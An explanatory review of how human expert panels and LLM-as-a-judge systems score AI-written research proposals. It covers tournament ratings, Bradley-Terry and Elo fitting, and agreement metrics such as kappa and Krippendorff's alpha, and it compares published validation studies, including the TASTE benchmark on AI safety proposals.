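# Human Judgement and LLM-as-Judge Scoring of Research Proposals: Where They Agree and Where Automated Tournaments Mislead

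## How people and language models score research proposals

A research proposal is a written plan for a study. It states a question, a method for answering it and usually the experiments that would test the method. People write proposals for funders, supervisors and colleagues. In the last few years, software built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of program behind chatbots) has begun to write them too, sometimes thousands at a time. A person or a program then has to pick the few worth pursuing.

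Many of these systems also use a language model to choose among the proposals. A model in this role is called a model judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge". The older method is a human panel, in which experts in the field score or compare the same proposals without knowing who or what wrote them. Human panels cost much more. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) built a program that drafts 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removes near-duplicates and ranks the rest with a language model. For the human side of the same study, they recruited 79 expert reviewers, gave them a week and paid $25 per review. Researchers disagree about how closely model judgments match human ones, partly because they measure the match in different ways.

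### What a proposal contains and what judges look for

Si and colleagues gave their human writers and their program the same seven-part template: title, problem statement, motivation, proposed method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases, and fallback plan. Their sample proposal, condensed from a published paper, concerns hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods. In the proposed method, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers those questions separately, and then revises the draft. One test case asks for politicians born in New York. The writer expects a model without this method to list Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago, and expects the checking questions to catch the mistake. A judge has to decide how much to believe these two predictions.

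Proposal templates vary; the one in *MotivGraph-SoIQ* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has sections for related work, risk factors and limitations. Many papers use "idea" to mean a full proposal of this kind. Because polished writing can sway readers, Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style, and the lead author then checked that the human-written ones had kept their content.

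Judges seldom give only a single mark. Review forms divide merit into qualities, and the same handful recur:

| Quality | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Whether the question or method differs in substance from earlier work |
| Feasibility | Whether someone could carry out the study with realistic time, data and equipment |
| Significance | Whether the problem matters and others would build on the answer |
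| Clarity | Whether a reader can follow the plan |
| Specificity | How much concrete technical detail the plan gives, such as named metrics |
| Soundness | Whether the experiments would support the claim: apt baselines, apt measures, a reason for each step |
| Overall quality | Which proposal, all things considered, is better |

Studies that use the same names for their criteria can give judges different instructions. For feasibility, Si and colleagues tell reviewers to picture a typical computer science PhD student with one to two months, plenty of paid access to commercial models and few GPUs. *Chain of Ideas* (2024), which describes both a proposal-writing program and a way to evaluate such programs, also includes obvious errors in the idea under feasibility, so its criterion overlaps with soundness. Soundness rarely appears under that name, and the closest criterion in *Chain of Ideas*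 is the technical quality of the experiment design. For novelty, Si and colleagues encourage reviewers to search the literature online, while *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has experts judge from the supplied abstracts and their own knowledge, without looking anything up. Two studies that both report agreement on "novelty" may therefore have given their judges rather different tasks.

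Some forms also include a rating for expected effectiveness, which is more a forecast of how likely the method is to beat existing ones than a description of the text.

None of these qualities can be scored against an answer key. A grader can run a piece of code or compare a translation with a reference, but Chen and colleagues point out that no single reference answer defines a good research idea. The difficulty differs by quality. A literature search can disprove a claim of novelty by finding one earlier paper, but it can't fully confirm the claim. Feasibility and effectiveness can be established only by running the study, and even then a failure may be due to the team rather than the plan. Significance depends on what other researchers do later. For overall quality, Chen and colleagues ask experts which idea they would rather put their own time and resources into, and two competent people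 can answer differently without either being wrong.

So studies of model judges mostly use a human panel as the standard, but experts disagree with one another, so that standard isn't fixed. Human-human agreement is how often, or how closely, two experts agree on the same proposals, and it is the baseline for any figure about a model judge.

### Single scores, pairs and tournaments

Absolute scoring gives each proposal a number on a fixed scale. Si and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10 and attach descriptions to points on it so that everyone interprets the numbers the same way. On their novelty scale, a 5 means that the idea differs from existing ones but not by enough for a new paper, and a 6 means that the difference is probably enough. A one-point error between these scores therefore changes whether the idea is judged novel enough for a paper. Descriptions help, but a judge can still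 score every proposal too leniently or give nearly all of them scores between 6 and 8.

In pairwise comparison, the judge chooses the better of two proposals instead of rating each on a scale, so a lenient judge and a harsh one can return identical verdicts. The verdict doesn't show how good either proposal is, because the better of two hopeless proposals still wins. Chen and colleagues, whose platform collects pairwise votes from human experts, let voters answer "Tie" or "Both Bad", but their main ranking counts either answer as half a win for each side. Unlike single scores, pairwise verdicts can also show an order effect, meaning that the judge changes its choice when the same two proposals appear in the opposite order. To reduce this effect, *Chain of Ideas* shows the model judge every pair twice, once in each order.

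A tournament is a schedule of pairwise comparisons whose results combine into a ranking. In a round-robin tournament, every entrant meets every other, which takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ entrants. A hundred proposals need 4,950 comparisons, or 9,900 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Si and colleagues ranked their program's proposals with a Swiss tournament, which needs far fewer comparisons. Each round pairs entrants with similar scores so far, and each winner gains a point. Five rounds for a hundred proposals take 250 comparisons.

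Using fewer comparisons makes the ranking coarser. If 32 proposals are compared over five rounds, and every pairing is between proposals with equal points, one proposal ends with 5 points, five with 4, ten with 3, ten with 2, five with 1 and one with 0. This identifies a winner but leaves the middle twenty proposals in two ties of ten.

*Chain of Ideas* and Chen and colleagues use the systems that wrote the proposals as entrants, rather than single proposals, so each rating combines verdicts on many texts. Researchers can also use more than one format, as Lei and colleagues do when they report both direct scores and ratings from a Swiss tournament.

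### From wins and losses to ratings

Counting wins is unfair when some entrants face harder opponents. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo worked out in the 1920s and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives each entrant $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

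An entrant twice as strong as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

Suppose a judge compares three proposals, A, B and C, several times:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | A wins 2, B wins 1 |
| B and C | 3 | B wins 2, C wins 1 |
| A and C | 5 | A wins 4, C wins 1 |

No general formula gives the strengths directly, but repeated updating finds them. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, proves that the following update reaches the best fit whenever one exists. Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the chance of that result under the current strengths:

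$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{ji}}{\sum_j w_{ji}\,p_{ij}}$$

The numerator sums the wins of $i$ and the denominator sums its losses, with less likely results weighted more heavily.

The strengths of A, B and C all start at 1 and are updated in that order. Their ratio is 3.74 : 2.18 : 1 after one pass and 4.04 : 1.98 : 1 after two, and it settles at 4 : 2 : 1. At the best fit, each proposal's expected wins equal its actual wins, which gives a quick check. A should win two thirds of its 3 comparisons with B and four fifths of its 5 with C, for a total of 2 + 4 = 6, which matches its actual wins.

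Strengths multiply, which makes them awkward to read. The Elo scale, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players, turns ratios into differences. An Elo rating is $R_i = 400\log_{10}\pi_i + c$, with $c$ any constant, and the win chance becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}.$$

If the average rating is 1000, A gets 1120, B gets 1000 and C gets 880. Only the gap between two ratings enters the formula:

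| Rating gap | Win chance of the higher-rated proposal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A lead of 100 points sounds commanding, yet the model expects the lower-rated proposal to win more than one comparison in three.

Since only the gaps between ratings matter, the results determine the ratings only up to an added constant. Adding 500 to all three would make them 1620, 1500 and 1380 and leave every predicted win chance unchanged. Newman makes the same point about the strength scale, where multiplying all the strengths by one constant changes nothing. Whoever runs the tournament therefore has to fix the scale by convention. *Learning when to rank* (Morel-Balbi and Kirkley, 2025) sets the average score to zero, while a leaderboard might set it to 1000 or 1500. So a rating of 1120 in one tournament is not comparable with 1120 in another unless something links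 the two. Even a high rating shows only that a proposal beat its rivals, not that it is good.

The fit can also fail. If C had lost all eight of its comparisons, it would have no finite rating, because lowering its rating would always improve the fit. Newman states that, in general, a chain of wins must lead from every entrant to every other. The lone unbeaten proposal in a Swiss tournament violates this condition. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley describe one repair, which amounts to giving every entrant one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent.

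Chess federations update ratings after each game or event instead of refitting everything, and some evaluations of language models do the same. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, the new rating is

$$R'_A = R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is the actual result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), $E_A$ is the win chance from the formula above and $K$ sets the size of the step. With $K=32$, A gains 6.4 points for beating C as expected and loses 25.6 for an upset. The drawback is that the sequence of comparisons can affect the answer. Let A and B both start at 1000 and win one comparison each. If A wins first, B finishes about 3 points ahead; if B wins first, A does. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks language models on questions about the scientific literature, uses a Bradley-Terry fit over all comparisons at once for this reason. So do Chen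 and colleagues. Both call the results Elo ratings, so the label alone does not reveal how someone calculated the number.

Any rating from a limited number of comparisons is uncertain. A common way to estimate the uncertainty is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the recorded comparisons, with repeats allowed, and refits the ratings to each sample to see how much they vary. Chen and colleagues use 1,000 samples. With few comparisons, an entrant's rating can vary by more than the gaps between entrants, and Morel-Balbi and Kirkley argue that a ranking should then show ties instead of giving every entrant its own place.

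### Measuring agreement

Suppose a human panel and a model judge each score five proposals from 1 to 10:

| Proposal | Panel | Model judge | Model minus panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| W | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| X | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Y | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Z | 3 | 5 | +2 |

The model judge can be assessed on ranking agreement, meaning how closely its ordering of the proposals matches the panel's, and on score calibration, meaning how close its scores are to the panel's. Which matters more depends on what the judge is used for. Common metrics measure one of these or a mixture of both.

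Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the panel and the model judge choose the same winner. Five proposals make ten pairs, and the panel ties W with X, which leaves nine pairs with a winner. The model judge agrees on seven of them and reverses two (it puts both W and X above V), for an accuracy of 7/9, or 78%. Soft accuracy keeps the tied pairs and gives half credit when one side declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Here it is 7.5 out of 10, or 75%. Guessing earns about 50% on either measure, so 75% is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

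Kendall's correlation, $\tau$, uses the same pairs. Its simplest form subtracts the number of reversed pairs from the number of agreeing pairs and divides by the total number of pairs, which gives (7 − 2)/10 = 0.5. The version usually used for data with ties, $\tau_b$, divides instead by the square root of the number of pairs the panel separates times the number the model separates, which gives $5/\sqrt{9\times 10} = 0.53$. Spearman's correlation, $\rho$, replaces each score with its rank, gives tied proposals their average rank, and takes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, which is 0.67 here. Both $\tau$ and $\rho$ range from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order), with 0 meaning no relation. They usually differ on the same data, so a $\tau$ from one study cannot be compared directly with a $\rho$ from another.

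Cohen's kappa is for categories, such as accept and reject, and corrects for luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance alone would produce. Let a score of 6 or more mean "accept". The two sides agree on every proposal but Y, so $p_o$ = 0.80. The panel accepts 60% of the proposals and the model judge 80%, and two judges who accepted at those rates at random would agree with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Kappa is then 0.24/0.44, or 0.55. An agreement rate of 80% looks a good deal less impressive once more than half of it could be luck.

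Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic but works with disagreement, and it copes with more than two judges and with missing scores, which is convenient for panels whose members each see only some of the proposals. It is

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two scores of the same proposal, which is 4.4 in the example. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two of the ten scores in the table, regardless of proposal, which is 7.02. Alpha is therefore $1 - 4.4/7.02 = 0.37$. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than if the scores were shuffled. Alpha also has versions for categories and ranks, which give different values. An alpha reported without its version is therefore hard to interpret.

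Mean absolute error and signed bias depend only on the differences between the model's scores and the human scores. Mean absolute error ignores the direction of each miss, so here it is (1 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2)/5 = 2.0 points. Signed bias keeps the direction and comes to (−1 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2)/5 = +1.6, so this model judge scores proposals 1.6 points too high on average. Both measures are needed because a judge that is 2 points too high on half the proposals and 2 points too low on the other half has a signed bias of zero but a mean absolute error of 2.

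Most of this judge's trouble is generosity, and generosity is easy to correct. Subtract 2 from each of its scores and the measures part company:

| Measure | Original scores | Scores minus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 78% | 78% |
| Soft accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Kendall's $\tau_b$ | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa (accept at 6) | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | 0.65 |
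| Mean absolute error | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Signed bias | +1.6 | −0.4 |

The subtraction sharply improves the calibration figures but leaves the order unchanged, so the model judge still places V, the panel's favourite, third. Someone choosing one proposal to fund would care far more about that mistake than about the 1.6 points, but none of the eight measures isolates it.

### Three positions

Researchers draw different conclusions from figures like these. *Chain of Ideas* argues that a model that picks the same winners as people often enough can replace experts and rank more proposals than any panel could read. Chen and colleagues argue that experts in the field should still make the decision, because a model may favour fluent, well-organised text and overlook a flawed method. Others hold that only the execution outcome counts, meaning the experimental result or the reviews of the finished paper.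 Si and colleagues rely on expert reviewers, but they concede that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and they proposed having researchers carry out the ideas to see whether the scores predicted the results.

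## The case for letting model judges stand in for experts

Much of the support for model judges comes from people who build proposal-writing systems and quickly run out of expert time to evaluate them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans. To test whether the training had helped, they had three experts compare a plan from the trained model with one from the original model for each of 100 machine learning research goals. With 45 minutes for each comparison, the study took 225 hours in total, shared among 25 experts. The team ran it once, at the end of the project, and relied on model judges for plans in medicine and other sciences.

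Other projects need many more verdicts. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes proposals by borrowing mechanisms from distant fields. Testing 29 combinations of system and language model on 277 research problems meant scoring about 8,000 proposals. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system, InsightAgents, in which several language models debate a draft, with three others. To rank the four on 100 topics, each judge made 1,200 comparisons and judged five qualities in each. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) searches for plausible combinations of concepts that current researchers are unlikely to try. Its evaluation needed thousands of pairwise judgments, and the paper calls expert raters on that scale "beyond reach".

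Model judges can also score proposals fast enough for their verdicts to be used in training, which a human panel could not do. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns to write proposals from another language model's scores of its drafts for feasibility, relevance and distance from earlier work.

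### The argument from human-human agreement

A model judge's low cost justifies using it only if its verdicts are good enough, and the argument that they are draws on how much experts disagree with each other. In Goel and colleagues' study, all three experts preferred the same plan on only 33 of the 100 goals. Liu and colleagues call scoring proposals inherently subjective and compare the disagreement between their two experts to that between conference reviewers.

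If experts differ this much, the argument goes, it is unreasonable to expect a model to match an expert every time. A researcher who asks one colleague to pick the best of ten proposals already accepts that another colleague might pick differently. If a model's choices differ from the first colleague's about as often as the second colleague's would, the researcher loses little accuracy by asking the model and saves a lot of time and money.

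All five papers tested their judges against people. The percentages below show how often two sides gave the same verdict, and $r$ is the Pearson correlation between two sets of scores.

| Study | What the experts judged | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 50 proposals, 2 experts | $r$ = 0.51 to 0.59 (top three judges) | $r$ = 0.56 |
| Artiles and colleagues | 10 pairs of completed reports, 50 participants | 68% | 58% |
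| Ma and colleagues | 150 comparisons on 10 topics, 2 experts | 63.7% and 65.0% | 44.0% |
| Goel and colleagues | 100 pairs of plans, 25 experts | 75.3%, 73.9% and 50.0% | Unanimous on 33 of 100 goals |
| Kargupta and colleagues, impact | 33 pairs, 2 experts | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Kargupta and colleagues, originality | 33 pairs, 2 experts | About 72% | 86.7% |

*IdeaScientist* makes the argument most plainly. Two experts and the model judges scored 50 proposals from nine systems on the same qualities. The best three judges correlated with the experts' average about as well as the experts correlated with each other, and Liu and colleagues concluded that such judges are "a reasonable proxy for expert assessment". The comparison slightly favours the models, because an average of two experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's scores. Pearson's correlation also ignores whether one scorer is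 consistently more generous than another by a fixed amount, so these figures don't test score calibration.

Artiles and colleagues report that their model judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. They recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each participant compared one pair of reports without knowing which method had produced them, and five participants saw each pair. The table shows that participants agreed with each other 58% of the time, close to the 60% that a four-to-one split among five raters would produce. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual participants on 68% of judgments and with the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval around the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the participants' 58%. The data therefore fit a judge that is as good as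 a typical participant at least as well as they fit a better one.

The participants were also reading completed reports. An automated program had already refined each idea, run experiments and written up the results, so readers could judge findings that a proposal does not have. The same paper uses GPT-5.5 to rank short ideas before any experiment, and the check with 50 participants did not cover that task. The available human ratings of short ideas are less encouraging. Ten paid raters scored ten ideas from each method, and the paper's own method and Claude, a rival language model, both averaged 4.03 for overall quality. In the GPT-5.5 tournament between the better half of each method's ideas, the paper's method won 72.2% of its matches and Claude won 27.8%. The results may differ partly because GPT-5.5 had to pick the idea that was plausible yet unlikely to occur to current researchers,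 which is a narrower criterion than overall quality.

### How ties and lopsided results change the figures

The largest apparent lead for model judges comes from Ma and colleagues. Two researchers in natural language processing each ranked four proposals on each of ten topics they knew well. They ranked novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness separately, with ties allowed. Pairing InsightAgents with each of its three rivals on every quality and topic gives 150 comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict as a researcher in 63.7% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 in 65.0%, while the two researchers agreed with each other in only 44.0%.

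In raw agreement, the models match the researchers far more often than the researchers match each other (64% against 44%). But one researcher declared ties in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the quality being judged, while the other researcher and both models never went above 17%. Ma and colleagues therefore also report non-contradiction, the share of comparisons in which the two sides do not pick opposite winners. This is 90.0% and 92.7% between the models and the researchers, and 90.0% between the two researchers. This measure is also imperfect, because a judge who calls everything a tie never contradicts anyone. If comparisons in which only one side declared a tie are dropped, the two researchers agree on 81% of the rest, and the models agree with them on 86% and 90%. The models still lead, but by much less than raw agreement suggests, and the lead is based on ten topics.

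Lopsided results can also make raw agreement misleading. Goel and colleagues compared three 2025 models with the majority vote of the three experts on each goal. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the majority on nearly the same share of pairs, 75.3% and 73.9%, but their Cohen's kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.44 and 0.27. Claude-4-Sonnet agreed on 50.0% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.08, so its overall preferences were close to useless for predicting the experts' preferences.

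The breakdown by quality shows that raw agreement can be badly misleading. When asked which plan better met the requirements of the goal, Claude-4-Sonnet agreed with the experts on 78.0% of pairs, but its kappa was −0.085. Both the model and the experts chose the trained model's plans so often that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 80%. The 78% figure would therefore give a developer no evidence that Claude-4-Sonnet could predict which plans the experts would prefer. Its kappa was also slightly negative (−0.045) on which plan would lead to better results. A majority vote of all three models agreed with the experts on 69.2% of pairs, a lower rate than GPT-5-Thinking achieved alone.

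### A study in which the experts agreed more

The judges in *Night Science* fall short of the argument's own standard. Kargupta and colleagues had two experts, one with more than 5 years of research experience and one with more than 15, compare AI-written proposals with reference proposals on the same problem. Each expert apparently judged 33 pairs, including 15 that both judged. On those 15, they agreed 12 times (80%) about likely citation impact and 13 times (87%) about originality. SciJudge, a model trained to predict which paper will gather more citations, matched an expert's verdict on impact 46 times out of 60 (77%).

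For originality, where the judge was GPT-5.1, the paper gives the result as 72.4% (43/60). But 43/60 is 71.7%, and 42/58 would give 72.4%, so one of the numbers is presumably wrong. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with the experts' 86.7%.

Fifteen shared pairs are too few to rank judges and experts reliably. One more disagreement between the experts about impact would have lowered their agreement to 73.3%, below SciJudge's figure. For originality, it would have taken three more disagreements. Kargupta and colleagues still treat both models as usable substitutes for human judgment, on the grounds that agreement in the low-to-mid 70s matches what earlier research on model judges found. This is a looser test than agreement between experts, since a model can pass it and still agree with an expert less often than a second expert would.

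### What the validation studies have in common

In each of these papers, the researchers who tested the judge also relied on it for their own results. This doesn't imply bad faith, and several papers report unflattering numbers, but no outside group chose the proposals, the experts or the measure of agreement. Ma and colleagues, for instance, counted only pairs that included their own system. The samples are also small because experts are scarce, which is why researchers turn to model judges in the first place. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their human study is small and that most of their evidence on quality comes from model judges.

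The proposals were also written by AI models. Goel and colleagues compared plans from two versions of one model, and all four systems in *Distill, Debate, Discover* ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Even the reference proposals in *Night Science* were written by GPT-5.1, which reconstructed them from the abstracts, reports and papers of projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. The figures therefore measure how well a model judges AI-written proposals against each other. A judge could do that well and still rate all AI-written proposals too high or too low against human-written ones. The subject matter is narrow too, mostly machine learning and neighbouring parts of computer science.

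### Judging systems on average

Model judges agree only modestly with experts on individual proposals, but supporters mostly use them to decide which of two systems writes better proposals on average, and a judge can make many mistakes and still be useful for that. Goel and colleagues concede that single verdicts are noisy but find a useful signal when many are combined. They apply the same reasoning to training, where scores can be imperfect "so long as they are directionally correct".

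The arithmetic is on their side if the mistakes fall evenly. Suppose experts prefer system A's proposal to system B's in 70% of pairs, and a model judge agrees with the experts 65% of the time whichever system they prefer. The judge will then choose A in

$$0.70 \times 0.65 + 0.30 \times 0.35 = 0.56$$

or 56% of pairs. Over 100 pairs, a majority of its verdicts will favour A about 87% of the time, and over 1,000 pairs more than 99.9% of the time. A judge that is wrong on every third pair can thus identify the better system almost without fail, although it makes A's lead look much smaller than it is.

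The experts' judgments of whole systems give this some support. In a separate blind comparison on 50 research problems, the experts consulted by Liu and colleagues preferred the trained version of IdeaScientist to every outside system except DeepScientist by a statistically significant margin. The model judge had also ranked DeepScientist highest among the outside systems running on the same language model. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, the two researchers rated InsightAgents highest on average but AI Scientist-v2 slightly higher on feasibility. The model judges' ratings showed the same main pattern.

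Differences in strictness also matter less for this use. Goel and colleagues had experts and model judges check plans against lists of requirements. When the experts judged a requirement met, individual model judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time, so their scores were much lower. Both groups still scored the trained model higher than the original.

However, this depends on the judge erring equally often whichever system the experts prefer. Suppose a judge agrees with the experts every time they prefer system B but only half the time they prefer system A. It also agrees with them on 65% of pairs, since 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. But it chooses A in only 35% of pairs, and collecting more verdicts makes the wrong answer look more certain. The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish this judge from one whose errors are balanced.

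The judges that Goel and colleagues used differ in this way. On machine learning plans, where experts preferred the trained model 70% of the time, GPT-5-Thinking preferred it 62% of the time, Claude-4-Sonnet 52% and Gemini-2.5-Pro 80%. All three pick the same winner, as the argument predicts. The team then trained another version on research goals from recent preprints in eight subjects and had the same judges compare it with the original model. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro preferred the trained version in 56% and 65% of comparisons, but Claude-4-Sonnet did so in only 29%. Each figure has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so sampling noise doesn't explain the disagreement. The experts had compared only machine learning plans, so there is no human verdict to show which of the judges was right.

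## The case that model judges do not share expert judgement

In all of those studies, the team that tested the judge also needed it for other work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested model judges for their own sake and found that most did no better than guessing. TASTE is a set of 92 pairs of proposals for research on AI safety, the study of how to reduce risks from AI systems. An experienced researcher chose the better proposal in each pair, and a model has to match that choice. The work came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Its motive is that models may one day take over parts of safety research, including choosing what to study.

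### Building the answer key

The proposals came from a scaffold, a program that gives a language model a fixed series of prompts. It started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for four-month fellowship projects. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted them. The team added its own questions, discarded others and kept 45. Opus 4.6 then drafted 80 short proposals for each question, and a series of model graders cut each set to three, leaving 135 in total.

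Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the results, with four assigned to each question. Working alone, each researcher read the question's three proposals side by side and scored each one overall from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and individually revised their scores. The two pairs never spoke to each other, so one pair's scores can serve as a check on the other's.

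From these judgments, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals as a test item only if one researcher, after the discussion, had strong confidence in judging both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. The two proposals could answer different questions, because all the scores used the same scale. This gave 166 items, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances. That left 92 items built from 50 proposals.

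The table shows how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the researchers in the other pair, leaving out ties.

| Preferences | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, before discussion | 328 | 53% |
| Same question, after discussion | 285 | 49% |
| Same question, after discussion, strong confidence | 58 | 68% |
| As above, with a two-point gap | 18 | 83% |
| Different questions, after discussion, strong confidence, two-point gap | 135 | 79% |
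| Final set of 92 items | 85 | 77% |

After discussion, agreement between the two pairs rose only among confident researchers, from 59% to 68%. Averaging each confident researcher's first score with their partner's gave 57% agreement, so discussion seems to have done more than average their scores. But each figure rests on so few comparisons that the nine-point rise could be chance.

The 77% should also be read with caution. When two proposals answered different questions, often no outside researcher had scored both, so Baig and colleagues drew one outside score at random for each proposal and checked which was higher. On the 50 items where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The 77% also depends on which items the cap removed. Random removals produced figures from 70% to 82%.

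### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
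| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of these disagreements come from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, which a conversation can often resolve. The two most common causes make up 44%, and careful reading doesn't remove them, because two researchers who fully understand a proposal can still expect different results from it or care about different things.

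Reviewers of grant applications disagree in much the same way. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) attributes much of their disagreement to emphasis on different aspects of quality rather than incompetence. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, an analysis of 134,000 reviews at four funders, puts the reliability of a single review, which is roughly the correlation between two reviewers of the same application, between 0.18 and 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers would agree on the better of two applications 56% to 59% of the time. By comparison, the 53% in the first round of TASTE is low but not surprising.

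The filters in TASTE are meant to get round such disagreement by keeping the cases where researchers do tend to see the same thing.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models from eight companies. Each model received the researchers' scoring instructions and two proposals, and estimated the probability that a particular researcher had scored the first one higher. The team ran every pair in both orders, with and without the original question, and averaged the estimates.

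Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 with 58%. Opus 5, which is strong on general tests, scored 51%, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 48% each. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. With only 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, and only Fable 5's score falls outside the range the team treats as consistent with guessing.

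Even that is weak evidence of skill. If 19 people tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs, the best of them would score about 60% on average, and their scores would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points around 50%. The models' scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. The comparison is rough, because the models' judgements resemble one another more than coin tosses do, but the ranking as a whole looks very much like noise.

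Fable 5's accuracy also rose from 48% to 60% as the team raised its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In a harder format, where the model scores one proposal at a time to two decimal places and the two scores imply a preference, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because a twelve-point rise on 92 pairs amounts to eleven more correct answers.

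More guidance had mixed effects. The "examples" in the table below are researchers' scores and comments on proposals for other questions.

| Model | No guidance | Instructions | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |

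The scoring instructions helped most models, while examples helped some and hurt others. This may be because the models' written reasons often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a given researcher seemed to like, which don't help in judging a proposal on its merits. The team therefore used only the instructions for the main results.

The wording of the task also mattered. When the team asked models for their own opinion instead of a prediction about a researcher, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% while Grok 4.5 fell from 58% to 50%. This reversed their order, so TASTE is not a sound basis for deciding which of the two is the better judge.

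A smaller analysis suggests what the models and the researchers disagree about. The team asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was newer. Fable 5's overall choices correlated strongly with its own ratings of importance (0.75), but those ratings correlated only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.23). Its novelty ratings correlated better with the researchers' choices (0.36) than with its own overall choices (0.12). The other four models showed the same pattern. Their ratings apparently reflected some of what the researchers valued, but the models gave it almost no weight when choosing.

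### How firm the gap is

Noisy labels explain little of the shortfall. On the 63 pairs where most of the outside researchers' comparisons agreed with the label, Fable 5 still scored 64% and Kimi K3 57%.

The small sample is a bigger concern. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without those pairs, 52 remain, human agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. With so few pairs, that gap could easily be chance, although most other models score near or below 50% on them. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69% when it could see the questions and 61% when it could not, compared with 76% for researchers. It did far worse on the other 18 pairs, partly because models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question. The order in which the proposals were presented also caused some of the models' errors.

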